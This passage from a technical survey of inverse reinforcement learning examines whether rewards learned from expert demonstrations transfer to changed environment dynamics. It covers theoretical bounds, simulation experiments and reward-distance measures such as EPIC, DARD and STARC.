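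Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how far apart two environments are with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. For two subspaces of undetectable changes it is always zero, because both contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle that remains after setting the shared direction aside. The rank condition requires only that θ₂ isn't zero, while their Theorem 3.10 takes its size into account. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss under any dynamics is at most

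ε / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

Here η is the constant from the earlier bound, and σ measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the reward. The proof is mostly geometric. Fitting one expert well confines the learned reward to a thin slab around the true reward and all rewards equivalent to it in that expert's environment. Fitting both experts well confines it to the overlap of two such slabs. This overlap is small if the slabs cross at a wide angle, but extends far if they are nearly parallel, as in the example with a small β.

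When θ₂ is small, halving it means that ε must be four times smaller for the same guarantee. The number of demonstrations the algorithm needs grows with 1/ε², so it rises about sixteenfold. The constants are also very large. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and λ = 1, the bound for entropy-regularised experts includes a factor of e²⁰ × 2¹², about two trillion. The theorem explains why some pairs of environments are better than others, but its bounds are far too loose for planning an experiment.

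For a single training environment, their earlier bound assumed a perfect fit to the expert. Theorem 3.11 allows for an imperfect one and limits the loss to

(2/η) · max( 2ε/σ , D² sin²θ )

where θ is again the largest angle between the old and new subspaces, and D is the same cap on the rewards as before. More data can shrink ε, but the other term stays. A good pair of training environments therefore differs a lot, while a single training environment should resemble the one where the agent will work.

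### Choosing where to observe the expert

A laboratory that can vary its environments may be able to pick informative ones. Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses dynamics from a fixed list in each round and observes an expert acting under them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ.

For each set of dynamics, the learner can calculate how sharply the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. Some changes produce a large response, so a few demonstrations reveal them, while others, such as averaged shaping terms, produce none. The learner adds up the information from all its demonstrations and selects the available dynamics that would add the most information about the least certain part of its reward estimate. It observes the expert there, updates the estimate and repeats.

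The calculation depends on the true reward, which is unknown, so the algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of it. How long this warm-up should last also depends on the true reward, so in practice the user has to guess.

After the warm-up, the loss under any of the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the dynamics can reveal together, not on how many dynamics are available. This matters when most of the dynamics are redundant. If 99 of 100 mazes reveal the same thing, taking them in turn yields only one demonstration in 100 from the maze that reveals something different.

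For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound has two parts:

loss ≤ (a part that shrinks like 1/N) + C · g(T') · B²

B is the largest size the weights can have and C is a constant. The factor g(T') measures how strongly behaviour under the new dynamics T' depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. If there are no such aspects, the second part is zero. Otherwise, only adding to the list of available dynamics can reduce it, however many demonstrations the learner sees. In the three-state example, a learner with access to both versions would soon learn that state B is better than state C, but never whether state A is better than state B. If new dynamics let the agent stay in A or B, its choice would depend on the reward levels the algorithm happened to assign them.

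The most informative environment is sometimes one where the expert cannot succeed. In one maze task, the algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other.

The guarantees cover small environments with a finite number of states. Each time the learner updates the reward, it must also compute a new optimal policy for every environment it has used, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. If the learner assumes the wrong λ, the bounds gain an extra error that grows with how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

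### Acting well when the reward stays ambiguous

When there is only one set of demonstrations and no good reason to restrict the reward, most algorithms return a reward that fits the demonstrations and plan with it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over all the fitting rewards is smallest.

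If the demonstrations in the three-state example all come from before the swap, and every reward lies between 0 and 1, the demonstrations fix the first of the two equations above but not the second. After the swap, going left is anywhere from 0.9 worse than going right to 1.1 better, depending on which reward that fits the demonstrations is true. Always going left could therefore lose up to 0.9, and always going right could lose up to 1.1. Going left 55% of the time limits the average loss to 0.495, whichever reward is true.

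Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It would be 0.95 here without any demonstrations. Watching the expert before the swap roughly halves it, and watching the expert in both versions brings it to zero. The measure is useful even to someone who doesn't adopt the cautious policy, because it shows whether the data are good enough for the intended use. If this loss is unacceptable, no policy can guarantee a smaller one from the same data, so the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

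The method needs a limit on the size of the rewards because the worst case is usually infinite without one. The answer depends on that limit and is also hard to compute. The paper's efficient algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another, but it doesn't search for the best policy in a new environment.

In a later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli raise some of these objections themselves. They describe worst-case methods as potentially too conservative and instead minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit the data. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under their average. The agent therefore only needs to plan with the average reward.

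For an entropy-regularised expert, the average of the rewards that fit its behaviour is log π(a|s), up to rescaling. Each fitting reward has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE_T[v(s')]. The average covers all functions v up to a certain size, so the terms for each v cancel with those for −v, leaving only λ log π(a|s). For a perfect expert, the average reward in every state the expert visited is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others.

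But log π contains only the expert's old policy, so an agent that plans with it still goes left towards C after the swap. Lazzati and Metelli observe the same tendency in a grid where the new dynamics reverse the direction keys. The planned policy there largely repeats the expert's key presses.

Lazzati and Metelli's method is better justified when the dynamics stay the same and the new task only adds a constraint, such as a region to avoid. If the expert is noisy and its behaviour is known in every state, all the fitting state-action rewards then rank the permitted policies in the same order, so the average is as good as the true reward. Under new dynamics, the ranking depends on which rewards are averaged and how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli chose the rewards and weights so that every policy the expert might have shown in training counts equally, but they note that these policies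 may not count equally in a different environment.

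## Simulation experiments with learned rewards under changed dynamics

The theory predicts that a reward learned in one environment can fail in another, and that learning a state-only reward or observing the expert in several environments should help. Researchers test these predictions in simulators, usually with the same design. They pick a true reward and compute or train an expert policy for it. A learning algorithm then infers a reward from the expert's demonstrations, without access to the true reward. The researchers change the dynamics, optimise a new policy for the inferred reward, and score that policy on the true reward.

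A low score can have several causes. The inferred reward may contain an averaged shaping term, which no amount of data from the training environment could reveal. There may be too few demonstrations to learn even the part of the reward that behaviour does reveal. Or the inferred reward may be fine, but the new agent failed to find a good policy for it.

Some experiments can distinguish between these causes. Solving a small problem exactly rules out poor optimisation. If scores level off as demonstrations are added, too little data is an unlikely explanation. Optimising the true reward in the new environment shows how high a score the optimiser can reach.

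### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues ran the founding experiment, using an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains the classifier described earlier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and learns a function f in the process. The agent's reward for each step is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the step came from the expert. This equals f − log π(a|s), where π is the agent's current policy. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the agent in effect maximises f plus the entropy bonus, with λ = 1.

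The learned function f ends up equal to the advantage under the old dynamics, which is log π(a|s) for the expert's policy. The algorithm therefore splits f into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) and transfers only g to the new dynamics.

In the three-state example, an expert with λ = 1 goes left about 71% of the time, so f must be log 0.71 = −0.34 for going left and log 0.29 = −1.24 for going right. B and C each have only one action, so f must be zero there. One solution sets g to 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, and h to the expert's soft values, which are 1.24 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. For going left, f is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34. In every solution, g is exactly 1 higher in B than in C, so an agent that optimises g after the swap correctly heads for B.

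The split works only because g cannot depend on the action. If it could, g could equal log π(a|s) and h could be zero everywhere, and the classifier would perform just as well. The state-action version of the algorithm therefore tends to return a reward that is useful only for imitation.

### Random problems, a shifted maze and a disabled ant

The simplest test used random problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues recovered this reward up to a constant with a state-only g, but recovered a shaped advantage with the state-action version. They then drew new transition probabilities and replanned with soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equation by repeated updates. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

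This fits the earlier result that an agent repeats its old choices when its reward is the advantage function from the old dynamics. After the transition probabilities are redrawn at random, those choices are unrelated to where the actions now lead, so repeating them should be about as good as guessing. This is the cleanest of the paper's tests because the problem is too small for optimisation failure to explain the poor performance. The test also favours the state-only version, because the true reward depended only on the state.

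The other two transfer tests involved continuous movement. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forced it round the left side during training and round the right side afterwards. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They also tested two alternative methods, GAIL and GAN-GCL. GAIL trains a classifier with no reward function built into it, so it provides a policy to copy but no usable reward. GAN-GCL resembles adversarial IRL but classifies whole runs instead of single steps. Each score below is the true reward, averaged over five runs.

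| What the new agent uses | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the agent did almost as well with the state-only reward as with the true one. With the state-action reward, it took the old path, which the wall now blocked, and scored about the same as the copied policy. One would expect these similar scores if the learned reward was mostly the advantage function under the old dynamics.

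The ant result is harder to interpret. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the optimal ant in the original environment runs sideways. Copying the original policy could not have produced that gait, so the reward must have carried some information about the goal. But the ant scored only about 41% of what the same optimiser achieved with the true reward.

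The shortfall has several possible explanations, and the table isn't enough to tell which is right. The true reward may depend partly on actions, which a state-only reward can't represent. A crawling ant also gets into postures that a healthy ant rarely adopts, so the classifier had little chance to learn their value. Or the learned reward may have been adequate but harder to optimise. To test this, one could use the learned reward to score both the crawling policy and the policy trained on the true reward. If the crawling policy scored lower, the problem was optimisation rather than the learned reward, and the opposite result would mean the reward was the problem.

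A failed transfer is weak evidence of shaping on its own, because the method may have trouble learning in general. GAN-GCL's state-only and state-action versions did about equally badly, but it had trouble learning even without a change in dynamics. On a standard ant task with 50 demonstrations, it scored 460.6, compared with 1,537.9 for the expert. Adversarial IRL with a state-action reward scored 1,238.6 on the same task, so its failure to transfer is much less likely to come from a general inability to learn.

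When the dynamics stayed the same, the state-only restriction lowered imitation scores. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9. The expert scored 1,811.2 and a random policy −988.4, so the restricted version got about two thirds of the way from random to expert. The usual reward for this task penalizes the force the motors use, which may explain part of the drop. The scores fell much less on the ant, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3, and on a swimming robot, from 139.1 to 136.4. Someone who expects the dynamics to change may accept these lower scores, but there is no reason to use the restriction for imitation alone.

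### Two experts in different winds

A state-only reward doesn't help if the true reward depends on actions. The alternative is to observe experts in more than one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a 6 by 6 grid with four possible moves. At each step, a wind pushed the agent one cell further in the wind's direction with probability β. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The true rewards were +1 or −1 for ten randomly chosen state-action pairs and 0 for the rest.

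The researchers then tested the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind that blew on every step. The other had no wind but rotated the controls, so that "right" moved the agent down, "down" moved it left, and so on. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert.

The learned reward came closer to the true one as the number of demonstrations grew. A stronger wind also improved transfer to both new environments. This agrees with the theory, because the second principal angle grows with the wind strength β, and this angle measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. At β = 0.01 the wind alters only one move in a hundred, so the two experts face nearly the same environment and the second expert's demonstrations add little information about the reward.

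The effect was larger with the rotated controls than with the south wind, probably because the wind adds the same push to every move, so "right" still takes the agent further right than "left" does. A shaping term averaged over the old dynamics would then be wrong by a similar amount for each action, which has less effect on which action the agent chooses. Rotating the controls changes where each action leads relative to the others, so the residual δ differs more between actions.

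The experiment varied the amount of data and the difference between environments separately, so its results can distinguish the effect of too little data from that of too little variety. Such a learner can also need a lot of data. Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, so even the smallest dataset held 100,000 decisions per expert, for a reward table with only 144 entries. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this need to overfitting, because the algorithm tries to match exactly how often each expert took each action in each state, including chance variation. They suggest reducing the number of free values in the reward.

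The search began from random rewards, and when the winds were weak, the result also depended heavily on that random start. Together, the two experts rule out every change to the reward except adding a constant, but at β = 0.01 the data only weakly constrain some of the other changes. Any such change present in the random start fades very slowly, and some of it may remain after 30,000 updates. Poor transfer in a weak wind could therefore reflect both too little data and an unfinished search. Both problems arise because the two environments are too similar.

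### Choosing the environments

If variety matters, the learner should do better when it can choose where to watch the expert. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the environment where they expected the current reward estimate to perform worst. They report that this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did. The method has no theoretical guarantees and requires a lot of computation. With 100 candidate environments, choosing the environment for the fiftieth demonstration requires solving on the order of 5,000 planning problems.

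Villin and colleagues compared this method with their own, which picks the environment expected to reveal the most new information about the reward. They used random problems with 20 states and five actions, and gave every state-action pair its own random reward, so a state-only reward could not have been correct. The learner could observe the expert in ten different deterministic dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the result under 1,000 new dynamics with random transitions and recorded the loss in the worst of them.

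The sets of ten training dynamics varied in diversity. In one kind of set, all ten were equivalent, meaning that a reward learned in any of them transferred perfectly to the rest. All methods performed about equally well on these sets, including those that learned a reward from one environment or copied the expert. This shows that these methods could learn from the data when the dynamics raised no difficulty. As the sets became more diverse, the methods confined to one environment increasingly levelled off, and further demonstrations helped them little. This is expected if the training environment lacks the information they need.

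The table gives 100 times the worst loss over the 1,000 new dynamics for two kinds of diverse set. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two of the ten dynamics. In the "arbitrary" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Expert observed in | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment next | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
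| IRL, environment design (Buening and colleagues) | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward from GAIL's classifier | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Imitation, one environment | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the uniform sets, IRL had a loss of 18.18 when it observed the expert in one environment and 3.15 when it observed the expert in ten environments in turn. Both versions used 100 demonstrations, the same loss function and the same planner, so the difference has to come from what a single environment leaves undetermined about the reward. Part of this ambiguity is due to shaping, and another part may be due to states that the expert never reached in one environment but did reach in another.

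Clever selection lowered the loss only from 3.15 to 2.86 in the uniform sets. In the arbitrary sets, it accounted for more than half of the total improvement over a single environment, because taking the environments in turn used many demonstrations on nearly identical environments.

Both kinds of set fell well short of their target angles. For the uniform sets, the researchers searched for dynamics with a second principal angle of 45 degrees between every pair, but the resulting sets averaged about 2 degrees. The arbitrary sets averaged about 33 degrees, against a target of 60. Under the bound for two experts, the arbitrary sets should have allowed better transfer, yet every method did worse on them. But the bound covers only pairs. Ten environments together can reveal something that is almost hidden in any two of them, so an average over pairs is a poor guide to what the whole set reveals.

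GAIL scored very poorly for a simpler reason. The researchers replanned using its classifier's output as the reward, instead of copying its policy. Fu and colleagues had already pointed out that a perfectly trained classifier gives the same output for every state and action. A constant reward contains no information, and an imperfectly trained classifier adds its remaining errors.

Villin and colleagues also let the learner choose among 100 random mazes of 49 cells, where the agent earned a reward for waiting at one of three goals. Choosing the most informative maze from the start required 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. The warm-up phase that their theory requires only slowed learning in these tests. Picking all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than taking them in turn.

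### Why imitation beat a reward learned in one environment

In both kinds of set, copying the expert from one environment lost less than learning a reward there and replanning. This seems to weaken the usual argument for IRL, that the reward is the part that transfers. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but the theory suggests a few possible reasons.

Copying the expert amounts to optimising the old advantage, which is the true reward shaped with the potential V*. The reward that IRL learns is also shaped, but its potential depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds. That potential is not guaranteed to do less harm than V* when the dynamics change. In the earlier three-state example with a potential of −10, a copied policy lost no reward after the change, while an agent that replanned went the wrong way because the shaped reward favoured it.

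The scoring may have made this worse. A planner looks for the highest total reward, even if that total is high only because the learned reward is wrong. If a few of the 1,000 test environments let the agent return repeatedly to an overrated action, a planner will find the loop, whereas a copied policy will enter it only by accident. Because the score is the loss in the worst environment, those few environments would determine it. The average loss might rank the two methods differently.

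These tests may also have been fairly easy for copying. An expert prefers an action partly for its immediate reward and partly for where it leads, and the part based on immediate reward stays correct under any dynamics. In the test environments, each action could lead to several states, which tends to make actions differ less in where they lead and gives the immediate reward more weight.

Robust imitation learns a single policy from experts in several environments, without inferring a reward. In the uniform sets it lost only 4.91, so most of the benefit there came from seeing more environments, and inferring a reward added a little more. In the arbitrary sets it lost 24.47, more than copying a single expert, while IRL with well-chosen environments lost 12.63. A single policy apparently wasn't enough when the right action varied more between environments.

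These results suggest that someone who can observe the expert in only one environment, and has no good reason to restrict the reward, should test plain imitation before relying on a learned reward. They don't count against learning rewards in general. In Fu and colleagues' maze, imitation also did slightly better, with a score of −29.9 for the copied policy and −31.2 for the state-action reward. In their ant experiment, the state-action reward did better, with −41.4 against −58.8 for the copied policy, but neither agent moved forward.

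### Treating sepsis in a simulator

Even when the ambiguity in the reward is resolved, the estimate still contains errors, and the new agent plans as if it were exact. Hao and colleagues studied how much these errors matter, using an existing simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their version has 128 patient states, 20-step episodes and eight actions, one for each combination of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The new dynamics shifted only 1.5% of the next-state probability on average, and at most 2.6% for any state and action.

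The method first has to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. It does so by fixing the reward for giving no treatment in every state. That is enough to remove the ambiguity, because the only averaged shaping term that leaves one action's reward unchanged in every state is zero. The learner then works with an intermediate function q₁(s,a), which satisfies a Bellman equation in the old environment, and computes the reward as

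r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − q₁(s, no treatment) + (the fixed reward for no treatment)

The obvious procedure, which the paper calls modular, is to estimate q₁ from the demonstrations, compute r, and then plan in the new environment. If the estimate of q₁ is off by e(s,a), the reward is off by e(s,a) − e(s, no treatment), and the planner optimizes this error along with the true reward.

But the same error also means that the estimate of q₁ no longer exactly satisfies its Bellman equation in the old environment. One can recover e from the size of that mismatch and correct the reward. The paper's coupled procedure does this implicitly by solving the equations of the old and new environments together, so a small error in fitting q₁ has almost no effect on the solution for the new environment. Neither procedure removes errors in the estimated dynamics.

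Each procedure received between 2,500 and 12,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 episodes from the new one that recorded no rewards. The coupled procedure helped most when expert data were scarce. With 2,500 expert episodes and a new agent that chose almost deterministically, it reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy hardly improved, with its loss compared with the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168. With a more random agent, the loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570. Better value estimates are useful for predicting how patients will do, but here they changed few treatment decisions.

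A third procedure started from the modular solution and adjusted both parts together. Its policy was as good as the coupled procedure's, with a loss of 0.168, but the squared error in its reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the coupled procedure and 5.6 for the modular one. Most of this error came from a poor estimate of q₁ for giving no treatment, which affects the reward for every other action. A policy can therefore score well in a new environment even when its reward is less accurate, so a good score in this kind of experiment doesn't show that the reward would work under other dynamics.

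The sepsis study does not test shaping. The researchers took the fixed reward for no treatment from the simulator's outcome reward, which someone watching real doctors would not know. They then scored policies on this normalised reward, so a policy could score perfectly even if the normalisation had picked the wrong reward.

The scoring also leaves out an effect of the change in dynamics. The simulator's outcome reward depends on the next state. It is +1 when the patient recovers and no longer needs treatment, −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. Its average for a given treatment therefore changes with the dynamics, like the average reward for climbing the wet ramp, while the normalised reward stays the same. This matters little in the main experiment, where moving 2.6% of the probability can change the average by at most 0.05 per step. A robustness check moved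 up to 15.7% of the probability, which could change the average by as much as 0.31. The coupled procedure kept its advantage in that check, but the advantage was measured only on the normalised reward.

### What the simulations leave out

In all of these studies, the expert is a program that pursues a fixed reward. In most of the small problems, the expert also follows the softmax model exactly, and the learner knows how random the expert is. This helps isolate the effect of the dynamics, since any failure must then come from something other than a wrong model of the expert. But human demonstrators forget things, change their minds and differ from one another. Hao and colleagues note that real datasets may mix demonstrations with different levels of randomness and measurement error, and that assuming the wrong level could affect both the reward and the resulting policy.

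The exact methods also ran only on small problems, with 16 to 128 states, where a program can plan perfectly and compute which changes to the reward are undetectable. Of these transfer tests, only the ant has both a complicated body and a neural-network reward, and its causes of failure are the hardest to separate. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

In these simulations, the true rewards are often random numbers assigned to states and actions. Real goals usually have more structure, such as a destination to reach or a force to avoid. A learner designed to use this structure has fewer rewards to choose among, so losses on random rewards may overstate the difficulty with real goals. But a learner built around the wrong structure, such as rewards that depend only on state when effort also matters, can do worse than these tests suggest.

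In the last step of the design, the researchers can score the new policy on the true reward only because they wrote that reward themselves. Someone who learns a reward because nobody could write one down has no explicit true reward to score against. The closest substitute is to compare the new agent's choices with the expert's in the new environment. But the learner could also train on those expert demonstrations, and then the reward would no longer have to transfer from one environment alone.

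## Measures of distance between reward functions

Training a policy on a learned reward is a slow way to evaluate the reward. As in the simulations, a bad score may be caused by the training algorithm, and a policy can also score well when the learned reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

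A distance between reward functions gives a single number for how much a learned reward differs from a reference reward. An evaluator can compute it before deployment without training a policy. The reference can be the true reward in a benchmark, but elsewhere someone has to supply a substitute. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, suggest fitting the substitute to a small set of hand-labelled rewards, or using an earlier version of the reward that has already worked well.

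Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't give a useful distance. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the optimal policies unchanged, while a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but favour opposite behaviour. Potential-based shaping can also add a term much larger than the original reward without changing the optimal policies.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

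Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first rewrites each reward R in a *canonical form*:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action and next state are drawn at random, including transitions the dynamics don't allow. M is the average of m(s) over all states, weighted by the same distribution used to draw the next state.

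Adding a shaping term with potential Φ changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant. The −m(s) in the formula therefore adds Φ(s), which cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, and γm(s') subtracts γΦ(s'), which cancels the shaped reward's γΦ(s'). The change in the M term cancels the remaining constants. All rewards that differ by such a shaping term therefore have the same canonical form.

For example, take two states, X and Y, with a reward of 1 for staying in X and 0 for every other step. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10, and give both states equal weight. The original reward has m(X) = 0.5, m(Y) = 0 and M = 0.25. The shaped reward has m(X) = 5, m(Y) = −5.5 and M = −0.25.

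| Step | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| X to Y | 0 | 9 | −0.725 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Positive rescaling does not change the correlation, so the distance no longer depends on the size of the rewards. In the example, the distance between the raw rewards is 0.67, almost as large as for uncorrelated rewards, but the EPIC distance is 0.

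A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If it optimises R_B when R_A is the true reward, then

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If one of those policies makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some time step and the coverage distribution gives it probability 0.01, K must be at least 50. The bound assumes finitely many states and actions and holds under any dynamics for which K is large enough.

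With uniform coverage of 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400. For γ = 0.9 and a reward of size 1, the bound is then 64,000 times the distance, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a distance below about 0.000016. Learned rewards rarely come that close. The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but whether a distance of 0.05 is small enough has to be tested experimentally.

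### Distances and returns in a changed maze

Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment in the point-mass maze from the original work on adversarial IRL, where the wall moves between training and testing. They learned rewards with four methods, measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using only data from the training maze, and then trained new agents in both mazes. The "mixed" coverage below comes from an agent that switches between random and expert actions.

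| Reward the agent optimised | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, training maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
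| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards fall into two groups, and the distance separates them correctly in both mazes. Within the better group, however, it predicts performance poorly. The reward learned from preferences is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, but training on it gave better results in the changed maze. The results there were even better than those from training on the true reward, which can only be due to how well training went.

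The experiment is weaker evidence about shaping than it may seem. Both adversarial rewards also failed in the training maze, so the change in dynamics can't be the main reason for their low scores. The agents trained alongside those rewards did well in that maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, which suggests that the rewards were sensible only on the transitions those agents made. Wulfe and colleagues note that the regression and preference rewards contained little shaping.

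Gleave and colleagues designed the mirage reward to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so under random coverage the mirage measured as closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. Mixed coverage revealed the difference. A distance reflects only the places its data cover, and an optimising agent may well go elsewhere.

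Still, EPIC takes little compute. For 25 comparisons on a simpler task, a quick version took 17 seconds, while training policies took over four hours.

### Transitions that cannot happen

To compute m(s), EPIC pairs each state with random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. It includes these transitions because new dynamics might make them possible, but a learned reward has no data about them. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The value a neural network returns for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages many such values into the canonical form.

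Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'') ]

Here, A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. Transition-based shaping still cancels even if the model has errors. Only the last term can involve impossible transitions, because S'' follows s' but may not be able to follow S'. Even then, the states are at least close together.

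Wulfe and colleagues tested this with a reward that was correct (up to shaping) on every possible transition and pure noise on the rest. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, agents trained on a preference-based reward scored 32.8, and agents trained on a regression reward scored 82.3. EPIC gave the preference-based reward the smaller distance, 0.165 versus 0.182, which is the wrong order. DARD had the order right, at 0.064 and 0.050, but you couldn't tell from those distances that one agent would score less than half as much as the other.

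DARD does badly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because subtracting the local average leaves little except noise. In the point-mass maze, it gave a good regression reward a distance of 0.195, while EPIC gave 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced DARD's distance to 0.016. The environment model can also cause DARD to miss differences between rewards. If a model of traffic never generates a collision, and the data contain none, two driving rewards that disagree only about collisions may look equivalent.

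The larger restriction is that DARD assumes the dynamics will stay similar after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend DARD for physical settings where the assumption is plausible. Someone worried about a change in dynamics has to supply a model of the new dynamics.

Possible transitions can also be missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that an agent moving one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. The usual estimate of EPIC divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number expected with complete data, so each missing reward counts as zero and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped a constant reward with random potentials of up to 20, which should always give a canonical value of about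 0. The standard deviation of EPIC's estimate was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages built from transitions that appear in the data, so that more of the shaping cancels. In the reported experiments, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at identifying which rewards came from the same agent. This is useful for interpreting behaviour, but predicting whether a reward will still work under new dynamics is a different task.

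### STARC: bounds in both directions

EPIC and DARD cancel shaping but not successor-state redistribution, the other change to a reward that demonstrations can't reveal. The EPIC distance can therefore be large between equivalent rewards and small between opposed ones. Suppose a button always opens a door. One reward gives 1 for the open door and another gives −1, but both give 1,000 if the door jams, which never happens. The shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0 although the two rewards favor opposite behavior. The regret bound still holds, but only because it scales with ‖R_A‖, which the 1,000 makes very large.

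*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen in any environment. It also gives two rewards that have a positive EPIC distance but rank all policies identically under any dynamics. Both reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small amount if it moves, and the second does the reverse. Under any dynamics, both give a positive expected reward for that action, so their expected rewards differ only by a positive scale factor.

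STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that cancel shaping and redistribution together, for one stated set of dynamics. The simplest member fixes any policy π, such as choosing at random, and computes its value function V under the reward in question. The canonical form is

c(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + γV(S') ] − V(s)

where S' follows the stated dynamics. This is how much better the action is than π's usual choice. Dividing by the overall size of c removes the scale, and an ordinary distance between the two results completes the measure.

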